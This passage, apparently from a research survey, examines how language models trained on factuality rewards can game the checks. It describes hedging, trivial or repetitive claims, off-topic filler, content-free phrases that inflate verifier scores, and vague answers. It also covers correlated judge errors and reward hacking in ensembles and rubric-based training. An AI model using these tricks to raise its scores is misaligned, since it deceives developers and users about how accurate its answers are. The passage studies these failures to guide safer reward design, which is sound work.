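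| The extractor skips the sentence | 6 | 6 | 1 |

If the extractor drops the hedge, the model can't raise its reward by hedging. But an honest "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure" then scores the same as a flat assertion, so the reward gives the model no reason to express doubt.

If the hedge stays in the claim, the result depends on how strict the verifier is. A strict verifier still requires evidence that the bridge opened in 1912, but a lenient one might accept the claim that it *may* have opened then, especially if the search finds no date at all. With a lenient verifier, a model therefore earns the most reward by hedging every sentence.

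If the extractor skips a hedged sentence, precision changes as if the claim had been deleted, though the reader still sees it. Hedging therefore raises expected precision when the claim is less likely to be supported than the rest. A reward term for level of detail would limit the gain, because the response gets credit for only six supported claims. An extractor that takes only verifiable statements, like VeriScore's, seems more likely to skip hedged sentences than one that treats everything in a text as checkable.

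Hedging a claim is a less reliable way to pass the agreement checks than broadening it. "May have opened in 1912" and "may have opened in 1913" can both be true, but neither entails the other, so a careful grouping model would put them in separate groups. They end up in the same group only if the model is lenient, or if the hedge is widened to a range that covers both years.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) penalises hedging directly, in a system that trains a model to write long image captions. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image, and assigns errors that lower the reward. Its instructions already count a hedge as an error when the image clearly settles the matter. The training program then multiplies the reward $R$ by a further penalty:

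$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\!\big(-0.1 \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of phrases in the caption that match a fixed list, including "possibly", "looks like", "roughly", "hard to tell" and alternatives such as "red or orange". The allowance $n_{\text{free}}$ is one phrase per 90 words. A 200-word caption can therefore contain two hedges without penalty, while seven would reduce its reward by 39%.

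Models trained with the penalty used 0.89 hedges per 100 words, compared with 1.75 without it. Accuracy barely changed. With the penalty, the average caption had 1.52 hallucinations and left out 0.80 important facts, compared with 1.60 and 0.76 without it. About half of the hedges seem to have been unnecessary, since the model could drop them without making more errors.

The phrase counter does not take the image into account, so it also penalises honest doubt about an unclear picture once the allowance is used up. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that a model might also learn hedges that are not on the list. The penalty would be harder to apply to factual questions, because an image usually shows what a caption should say, whereas a search for an obscure date may find nothing, and a hedge may then be the most accurate answer.

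### Trivial and repeated claims

Some claims are true of almost anyone who might have a biography. In an early demonstration, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, asked ChatGPT to state something tautological and easily verifiable about the French footballer Adil Rami, and to repeat it in different words. It answered that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league. Factual precision counts each of these claims as much as a correct claim naming a club he played for.

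Jiang and colleagues then trained models to write this way without being asked. They wrote a few uninformative and repetitive biographies by hand, used them to generate many more, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, on the results. They then gave both models an ordinary request for a biography. The table shows the models' factual precision under FActScore and SAFE, with and without a filter called CORE.

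| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 82.2% on FActScore with statements that contained almost no information, far above the 54.0% that Mistral got for ordinary biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a model has to generate at least one correct fact about the person before it can repeat it.

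Trivial claims can also offset false ones in the score. A response with ten true and ten false claims has a precision of 0.5. Adding 20 true but trivial claims raises this to 0.75 without correcting any of the false ones. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took supported claims from ordinary biographies, falsified each with a probability of one half, and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals, but this never happened when CORE was used.

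The agreement checks have the same weakness, because nearly every sample will include the claim that a footballer plays football. If a biography has five doubtful claims with an entropy of 1 nat each, adding 15 trivial claims with an entropy of 0 lowers the average from 1 nat to 0.25.

CORE works between the extraction of claims and their verification. It starts from a list of statements that are obvious for the topic, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". It then weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those statements:

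$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{what is obvious})$$

A claim that follows from the obvious statements has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, while a claim with a probability of 1 in 100 has a weight of 4.6. In practice, a small language model estimates the probability of the claim given each obvious statement separately, and the program uses the lowest weight. Subtracting a small constant makes the weights of obvious claims negative, so the program leaves those claims out.

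To remove repetition, CORE selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. If a response states that someone was a pilot and that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11, only the second claim counts. The weights also stop a model from covering every possibility. If a response claims that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one claim must be true, but CORE would select the combined claim that it landed both ways, which is false.

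The filter does not remove moderately vague claims. If the bridge was equally likely to have opened in any year of the twentieth century, "1913" has a weight of $\ln 100$, or 4.6, and "in the 1910s" has a weight of $\ln 10$, or 2.3. The weights measure the difference in specificity that the three checks miss. But CORE uses them only to choose claims, and each chosen claim then counts equally, so a response that gives only the decade would keep its perfect precision. A developer would have to put the weights into the score itself to make the exact year score higher than the decade.

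The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions scored with SAFE, it reduced the precision of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3% and that of the uninformative answers from 83.6% to 4.2%. It therefore still separated the two styles much better than SAFE did alone.

### Filler claims

Filler claims can be specific and informative but irrelevant to the question. Chen and colleagues noticed this problem in early experiments, when they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

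Amatya and colleagues found similar answers when they retrained a model with the method of Chen and colleagues. The main term of that reward is $S/(1+T)$, for $S$ supported claims out of $T$. A typical biography had about 10 supported claims out of 25, for a score of $10/26$, or 0.385. One more supported claim raises the score to $11/27$, or 0.407, whatever the claim is about. In general, the gain from adding a supported claim is

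$$\frac{S+1}{T+2} - \frac{S}{T+1} = \frac{T+1-S}{(T+1)(T+2)}$$

which is always positive, because $S$ can't exceed $T$. The gain is largest, for a response of a given length, when few of its existing claims are supported. A model that knows little about a person therefore benefits most from changing the subject.

The reward also includes a relevance term, but it adds at most 0.1. Adding six filler claims to the typical biography raises the main term by more than that, to $16/32$, or 0.5.

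The table shows some of the answers given to biography requests during a first training run, which left out the relevance term.

| Subject of the request | What the answer covered instead | $S/(1+T)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | What garden designers do | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
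| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

In the first answer, the model began by saying that it might have no information about Suarez. If it had stopped there, it would have made no claims and scored 0. It went on to say that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, which raised its score almost to the maximum.

In the main run, 36% of the biographies contained at least one filler claim. That figure is probably too high, because the language model that judged relevance seems to have labelled too many claims irrelevant. Two annotators checked a sample of its judgments. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

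VeriScore also credited fragments and duplicates. In one biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them as supported. In another response, it counted "was a community leader" twice because one version had a grammatical error. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 claims in the audit were not claims at all.

Filler also passes agreement checks that average over claims. A model may give a different birthplace for an obscure designer each time, but it will consistently say that designers think about soil. Adding such statements lowers the average entropy, just as trivial claims do.

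### Phrases without content

Verification can also fail because the verifier responds to wording. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score whether a summary agrees with its source document. They wrote two pieces of text that add no facts to a summary. One is the fragment "the document discusses", built from word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric scored highest. The other is a sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document.

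On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on four of the metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck). Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one hand-picked case, a statement about the PlayStation 4's release date had an AlignScore of 0.33, which rose to 0.76 when the assertion was added after it.

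All four of those metrics use comparatively small models trained to compare texts. The same phrases barely changed the ratings when Ramprasad and Wallace prompted GPT-4o-mini to rate the summaries. FActScore and VeriScore also use prompted language models, so this trick may not work on them. But live training pushes developers toward smaller verifiers, because the program has to score every response quickly.

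Reinforcement learning could find such phrases by chance, if some of the sampled responses happened to contain one.

### Weighting claims by importance

Filler and trivial claims raise the score because every supported claim counts equally. Equal weighting also means that leaving out the main point barely lowers the score. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured this using GPT-4o's one-paragraph replies to 6,733 questions and requests. GPT-4o also wrote two altered versions of each reply, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information falsified.

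For open-ended requests, such as biographies, removing the key information changed the average FActScore from 83.62 to 83.58. For questions with a single answer, removing that information raised the score slightly. Falsifying the answer lowered the score by only about six points, because the average response to such a question contained 22 claims.

Wanner and colleagues had a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, regardless of whether the claim was true. They calculated precision on the vital claims alone, and recall as the share of vital facts from reference documents that the response contained. The table gives the results for questions with a single answer.

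| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.58 | 82.75 | 76.63 |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.81 | 72.22 | 48.73 |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.44 | 27.45 | 36.70 |

Weighting claims by importance made falsified answers much easier to detect, but precision still missed the omissions. Only recall detected those, and it requires a list of what a good answer should contain. In one example, the altered response had no vital claims left, so its precision on vital claims was zero divided by zero. Refusals cause the same problem for ordinary precision.

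The method was less useful for open-ended requests. Precision on vital claims fell only from 82.69 to 75.40 when the key fact was false, partly because it is unclear which facts in a biography matter most.

Using precision on vital claims as the training reward would stop rewarding a model for adding facts about garden design, but it would probably do little to discourage vagueness. A labeller would probably call "The bridge opened in the 1910s" vital because it addresses the question directly, and the evidence supports it. Wanner and colleagues tested these scores only as measures of finished responses.

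### When a vague answer is right

Vagueness is often honest. If a model's samples are split between 1912, 1913 and 1915, they don't justify stating any one of those years as fact. "Between 1912 and 1915" is true, and it gives the reader a rough idea of the model's uncertainty.

A model can choose its level of detail by giving the narrowest answer that is likely enough to be right. If the share of samples giving each year were an accurate probability and a developer required 80% confidence, the model should answer "1912 or 1913". At 95%, it should give the whole range. If 97% of its samples gave the same year, it should give that year alone. An evasive policy would answer "in the 1910s" in all of these cases, so the useful test is whether answers become more specific when the model can reliably give more detail.

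The shares are not always accurate probabilities. A model that always answers 1912 would pass any confidence threshold, even if that answer is wrong. Conformal factuality methods address this by using questions with known answers to set a confidence cutoff, then removing or loosening claims below it so that the rest are correct at a chosen rate. Linguistic calibration similarly aims to match the confidence a model expresses in words to how often it is right. Both need some known answers, which the three checks do not provide.

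*ClaimDiff-RL* similarly instructs its judge to accept an ambiguous description when the image is ambiguous and to treat it as an error when the image is clear. A text-only verifier could penalise "in the 1910s" when its documents give the exact year. However, it would also penalise a model that was vague because it did not know the year, and so encourage guessing.

### Which of these moves grow during training?

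Much of the evidence shows only that a particular change to an answer would raise its score. Jiang and colleagues prompted one model to write trivial claims and trained others to imitate such text, but did not use factual precision as a reward. Ramprasad and Wallace inserted their phrases by hand. None of the experiments described here measured whether answers became less specific during training.

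The comparison in *ClaimDiff-RL* shows that a penalty reduces hedging. The paper gives no hedging figure for the model before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show whether training without the penalty increased hedging.

Filler has appeared in models trained on a factuality reward, but the evidence that training increases it is weak. Chen and colleagues describe a single case and don't say how common such answers were. In Amatya and colleagues' experiments, every trained method that wrote long answers produced filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies, so the method with the reward described above was at the low end of that range. Counting the supported claims that remain after removing irrelevant ones allows a comparison with the untrained model.

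| Model | Filler per biography | Filler per answer to fact-seeking instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.4 of 12.0 supported claims (12%) | 4.0 of 19.9 (20%) |
| Trained with the method of Chen and colleagues | 1.1 of 10.1 (11%) | 4.4 of 17.6 (25%) |

The share of filler did not grow on biographies but grew by about five percentage points on the other instructions. Part of that increase may come from the supervised training before reinforcement learning. The run was about a tenth as long as the original, so it is weak evidence of what longer training would do.

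Amatya and colleagues tracked repetition in only one case, and there it fell. They retrained a small model, gemma-2b, with FactAlign, which labels a response desirable when its F1@100 under SAFE is above the model's own average. The share of responses that repeated a sentence at least three times dropped from 33% to 19%. The responses also became shorter, with claims per 100 words rising from 7.7 to 10.0, and the number of unsupported claims grew faster than the number of supported ones.

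## Does combining different checks prevent gaming?

Adding a check helps when it catches errors that the other checks miss. Alansari and Luqman argue that no single kind of detector works well in all circumstances, and recommend combining kinds with different weaknesses. A combination gives less protection the more often its checks fail on the same response.

Suppose self-consistency and semantic entropy each miss 20% of a model's errors, and claim verification misses 10%. If they miss errors independently, the share that escapes all three is

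$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.004$$

or 0.4%. If the first two always miss the same errors, the second adds no protection and 2% escape, five times as many. If claim verification also misses only errors that the first two miss, 10% escape, which is no better than using claim verification alone.

Two checks can also overlap partly. If their miss rates are $a$ and $b$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, then

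$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors get past both, compared with 4% if the misses were independent. If claim verification is still independent of these two checks, 1.2% of errors get past all three.

These figures assume a veto, where one failed check rejects a response. If the scores are averaged instead, a response can still earn a good reward when one check catches its error, as happens with the policy that always answers 1912. A veto also rejects more correct answers. If each of the three checks independently rejects 10% of correct answers, only 73% pass all three.

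### Shared samples and separate evidence

Self-consistency and semantic entropy are far from independent, because both are calculated from the same samples. If all ten samples agree, self-consistency is 1 and entropy is 0. If nine agree, entropy is 0.33 nats. If five agree, it ranges from 0.69 to 1.50, depending on how the other five are spread. Semantic entropy therefore adds some information when agreement is low but almost none when it is high. A wrong answer that the model always repeats passes both checks, so for these errors the 2% figure is more realistic than 0.4%.

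Drawing separate samples for each check would not help much. Both checks would still measure the same model's distribution of answers, so a model that always outputs 1912 would output it in the second set of samples too.

Claim verification uses evidence from outside the model, but it can still make errors. The search can find nothing or return a page about the wrong subject, and the judge can misread the right page. Alansari and Luqman describe retrieval-based detectors as extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside knowledge.

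Retrieval can also return the same errors that the model makes. For example, a model may have learned a false date from a web page that the search then returns as evidence. Suppose claim verification misses 30% of the errors that the model repeats consistently and 5% of the rest. If consistent errors are a fifth of all errors, its overall miss rate is still 10%, but 6% of all errors now escape the three checks. A developer who knew only the three separate miss rates could not tell this case from the one in which 0.4% escape.

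### How many errors come with full agreement?

Semantic entropy is zero when a model's sampled answers all have the same meaning, so it can't detect a hallucination in those cases. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They sampled ten answers to most questions in seven datasets, using four models that included GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose answers were all grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

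The upper end of that range probably overstates the problem. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and did not test whether the answers entailed each other. This method can put answers with different digits in the same group. The correct answer to one of their questions was "December 15, 2022", and the model gave the right day but the wrong year, 2021. They also wrote the financial texts to contain confusingly similar names and figures. A strict entailment test would probably have found more groups.

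A second kind of signal, token uncertainty, is based on the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. Among questions with a single meaning group, it was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But in 21% to 56% of the single-group hallucinations, depending on the dataset, the model repeated one wrong meaning with lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer.

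Combining the two signals often improved detection. A classifier trained on both had the best or tied-for-best AUROC in 11 of 26 model-dataset pairs, and one version was within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. The gain was uneven, as the table shows for GPT-4.1-mini on two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Token uncertainty | Combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.508 | 0.747 | 0.763 |
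| AmbigQA | 0.631 | 0.637 | 0.532 |

On AmbigQA, the combination did worse than either signal alone. The classifier also needed examples that someone had already labelled as hallucinated or correct.

Consistent errors also occur in agents, which are language models that take several steps with tools before answering. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs. It called a question consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions. The last column of the table shows the share of questions with a wrong majority answer that were consistent.

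| Model | Accuracy of one run | Consistent and wrong, of all questions | Consistent, of wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 10.0% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 9.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 9.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 5.5% | 25% |

The most accurate model had the largest share of consistent errors, so disagreement between runs was least useful for finding its mistakes. Four models are too few to establish a trend. The percentages are somewhat too high because the scoring program rejected some correct answers, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference had an ampersand. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the apparent consistent errors were correct answers that the program had rejected.

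The agents made consistent errors even though all four could search the paragraphs that contained the answers. Mehta attributes these errors to early wrong actions that commit an agent to the wrong path. A verifier that searches separately for each claim might avoid this problem, since it does not have to follow the agent's path.

Agreement between runs was still a useful filter for most models. When three runs gave the same answer, that answer was right 87% to 88% of the time for every model except Gemini, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs. Agreement barely helped for Gemini, whose unanimous answers were right 73.4% of the time.

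Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tried to recognise the questions on which agreement is misleading, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on 65.7%. Voting would have the same effect on the bridge question, where a single sample gives the right year, 1913, 30% of the time, but 1913 would win a vote over 64 samples only about 3% of the time.

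Bahuguna then tested a rule that accepted the most common of eight answers if at least three quarters of the samples agreed, and otherwise took the full vote. With Qwen, the rule scored 36.8%, about the same as always voting. Even on the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

A second rule used token entropy, which differs from semantic entropy, and it also failed. Bahuguna first attributed both failures to the models' confidence not tracking correctness, but later withdrew that explanation. The token entropy was an average over about 600 tokens of reasoning, so it mostly reflected how fluent the text was. The failure of the agreement rule remains unexplained. Both models are small and the questions are very hard for them, so the results are weak evidence about larger models or easier questions. They do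 suggest that high agreement can't be trusted without checking it against some known answers.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A combined reward usually uses several language models. One extracts the claims, another judges whether documents support them, and a third decides whether two samples mean the same thing. A developer could choose models from different companies in the hope that they make different mistakes.

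In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company had more correlated errors, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

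Shared mistakes make grading less accurate. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Similarly, if a judge without documents would also answer that the bridge opened in 1912, it would accept the policy's error. Documents should reduce this effect, though a judge might still rely on its own memory when the documents are unclear.

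Newer results also suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right. Their vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

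The most relevant of these experiments tested entailment, the judgment on which both semantic entropy and claim verification depend. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of statements are related. He compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators, and converted the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

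$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any group of judges whose errors are positively and equally correlated.

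| Test | Best single judge | Vote of nine | Expected if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Better ways of weighting the votes, even with access to the right answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many items on which humans disagreed, so judges would probably do better on the simpler question of whether a document gives a certain date.

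Combining judges can still help when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

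These results weaken the case for treating sampling and retrieval as separate checks in a factuality reward. If the same model groups the samples and checks the claims, the same mistake can cause errors in both. For example, a model that treats "construction finished in 1912" as equivalent to "opened in 1912" would merge samples that should be separate and accept a document about the construction as proof of the opening.

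### Why training is a harder test

All these error rates come from models that were not being trained to pass the checks. Training a model to pass them amounts to searching for responses that every check accepts.

Suppose that each check returns only pass or fail, that passing all three earns a reward of 1, and that the model cannot answer a certain question. All its answers are wrong, and 0.4% of them pass. In a group of ten samples, the chance that at least one passes is

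$$1 - 0.996^{10} \approx 0.04$$

After 100 such groups, the chance that at least one wrong answer has passed is 98%. When one passes, its advantage is +0.9 and that of each of the other nine answers is −0.1, so training makes it more common. If 2% of the wrong answers pass because the first two checks fail together, 18% of groups contain at least one that passes. Independent checks therefore delay the discovery of a wrong answer that passes, but they do not prevent it.

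The damage depends on whether the model can also answer correctly. If 30% of its answers are right and the checks accept them, right answers outnumber the wrong ones that pass by about 100 to one and receive most of the reinforcement.

An average miss rate also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. If the checks miss 0.4% of errors on average, they might miss a few errors on every question, or they might miss every error on four questions in a thousand, perhaps because a popular website has those facts wrong. On those four questions, the first wrong answer the model samples earns the full reward.

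The model can also learn a way of writing that passes the checks on thousands of questions, such as giving decades where the question asks for years, whereas a particular wrong date is useful on only one. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, learning such a strategy on one makes it more likely to use the strategy on others. The strategy can become the model's usual behaviour even if it is so rare in ordinary text that it has almost no effect on a detector's measured accuracy.

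### Ensembles of reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran an early test of training with combined rewards in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Each of their ensembles combined the scores of five reward models, which are language models trained to score responses, usually on examples of which of two responses people preferred. In some ensembles, the five models shared their initial training on general text and differed only in the later training on scoring. In others, each model had its own initial training, which made the five more diverse.

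Reward models with about the same accuracy on ordinary text disagreed about unusual text. When two reward models with different initial training each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. They disagreed even more about responses from a policy trained to get high scores from one of them. A developer would want this disagreement because a response that exploits one scorer's mistake gets a low score from the others.

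Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a larger reward model. In the runs with the smallest scorers, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 let the policy move further from its starting point. The larger model's average score then fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single scorer, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with a diverse ensemble.

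They also found five reward hacks that the diverse ensembles did not prevent. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% among the answers people had preferred. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

The news summary task is the closest of these cases to a factuality reward because its scorers judged whether the source article supported the summary, much as claim verification checks claims against retrieved documents. Ensembles brought only small improvements, and ensembles of diverse scorers did little better than ensembles of similar ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the same simple strategy, writing very little, worked on all the scorers. Whatever its initial training, a scorer has little to reject in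 a short summary without numbers.

They attribute the surviving hacks to how far the policy moves. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases, which is a good warning. But far from their training examples, they can all make the same wrong guess, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confidence.

### Mean or minimum?

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared aggregation rules, but they tested the minimum only for choosing among finished responses, not for training the policy. The starting model wrote 64 summaries of each post, or 32 replies in each dialogue, and they kept the one with the highest reward. The table shows how often the larger reward model scored that response above an ordinary one from the starting model. The ensembles in the table are the diverse ones.

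| Task and size of scorers | Single scorer | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, small | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, medium | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, large | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, small | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, medium | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue, large | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

Taking the minimum of the scores beat using a single scorer in every row, but it beat the mean only on summaries with the smallest scorers. The closest method in the training experiments was subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, which lowers the reward when scorers disagree. It did about as well as the mean alone.

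These results do not settle which rule suits the three hallucination checks. The five scorers were versions of the same model doing the same job, so a much lower score from one of them was often noise. A low score from claim verification is more informative when both agreement checks score high, because it may be the only sign of a consistent error. Taking the minimum keeps that low score, whereas taking the mean blends it with the two high ones. Neither rule helps with a vague answer that passes all three checks.

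### Four evaluators and a few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics without using known answers. For each solution, a prompted language model answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the basic version, this evaluator was the model being trained.

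At first this worked almost as well as training on known answers, raising accuracy from about 30% to more than 90%. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions had filled up with repeated answers and empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, which made the evaluator more likely to output "yes" for wrong solutions.

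They then used four evaluators: the model in training and fixed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had learned to write in ways that most of the evaluators accepted.

The aggregation rule in this test was fairly strict. Averaging logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and taking a root:

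$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\ln p_j = \ln\big(p_1p_2p_3p_4\big)^{1/4}$$

If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but this rule gives 0.29. A single low probability could therefore have greatly reduced the reward. The collapse suggests that too few evaluators kept giving low probabilities. Rentschler and Roberts did not run the same four evaluators with an ordinary mean or a minimum, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the rule mattered.

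Giving the evaluator a small number of known answers worked much better than adding extra evaluators. When the evaluator had the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgment of what is correct. Using the logarithm of the evaluator's probability as the reward may also have helped. Suppose an evaluator that can see the true answer gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.001, and one that cannot see it gives the same solution 0.9. The rewards are −6.9 and −0.1. Raising the second probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward, so one problem with a known answer can outweigh dozens of small gains from persuasive writing. Because the model uses the same persuasive phrases across problems, training on a few problems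 where they earn no reward can discourage them on all the others.

### Stronger verifiers and incomplete criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model called the verifier decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it credited. Some policies trained with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the verifiers' decisions but did not affect training.

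Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation by taking the criteria that a verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculating the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Questions | Weak verifier, start to end | Strong verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, most of the late gains were false, and the verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the policy trained with this verifier lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450. With the strong verifier, the share of false credits was much lower and did not grow, but it stayed well above zero. The panel can also be wrong, and each setting had only one training run.

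Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92.1%. The weak verifier then produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, a difference that was hard to predict from the nine-point gap in agreement.

About a third of the verifiers' false credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion, another third to responses that never stated the required point, and the rest to responses that were merely on a related topic. These proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers, in both subjects and throughout training. This suggests that a reward requiring both verifiers to agree would have weaknesses that a policy could find, although it does not prove that the two would accept the same responses.

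A more accurate verifier also could not correct for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

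Here the reward encouraged saying too much, whereas the news summaries became too short. In both cases, changing the scorer did not prevent the strategy, because the weakness was in what the scorers were meant to measure.

### Do these results apply to hallucination checks?

None of these experiments trained a policy on self-consistency, semantic entropy and claim verification together. They used reward models or language models as judges, mostly on tasks other than open-ended factual writing. How far their results apply here depends on which part of the combined reward a gaming strategy exploits.

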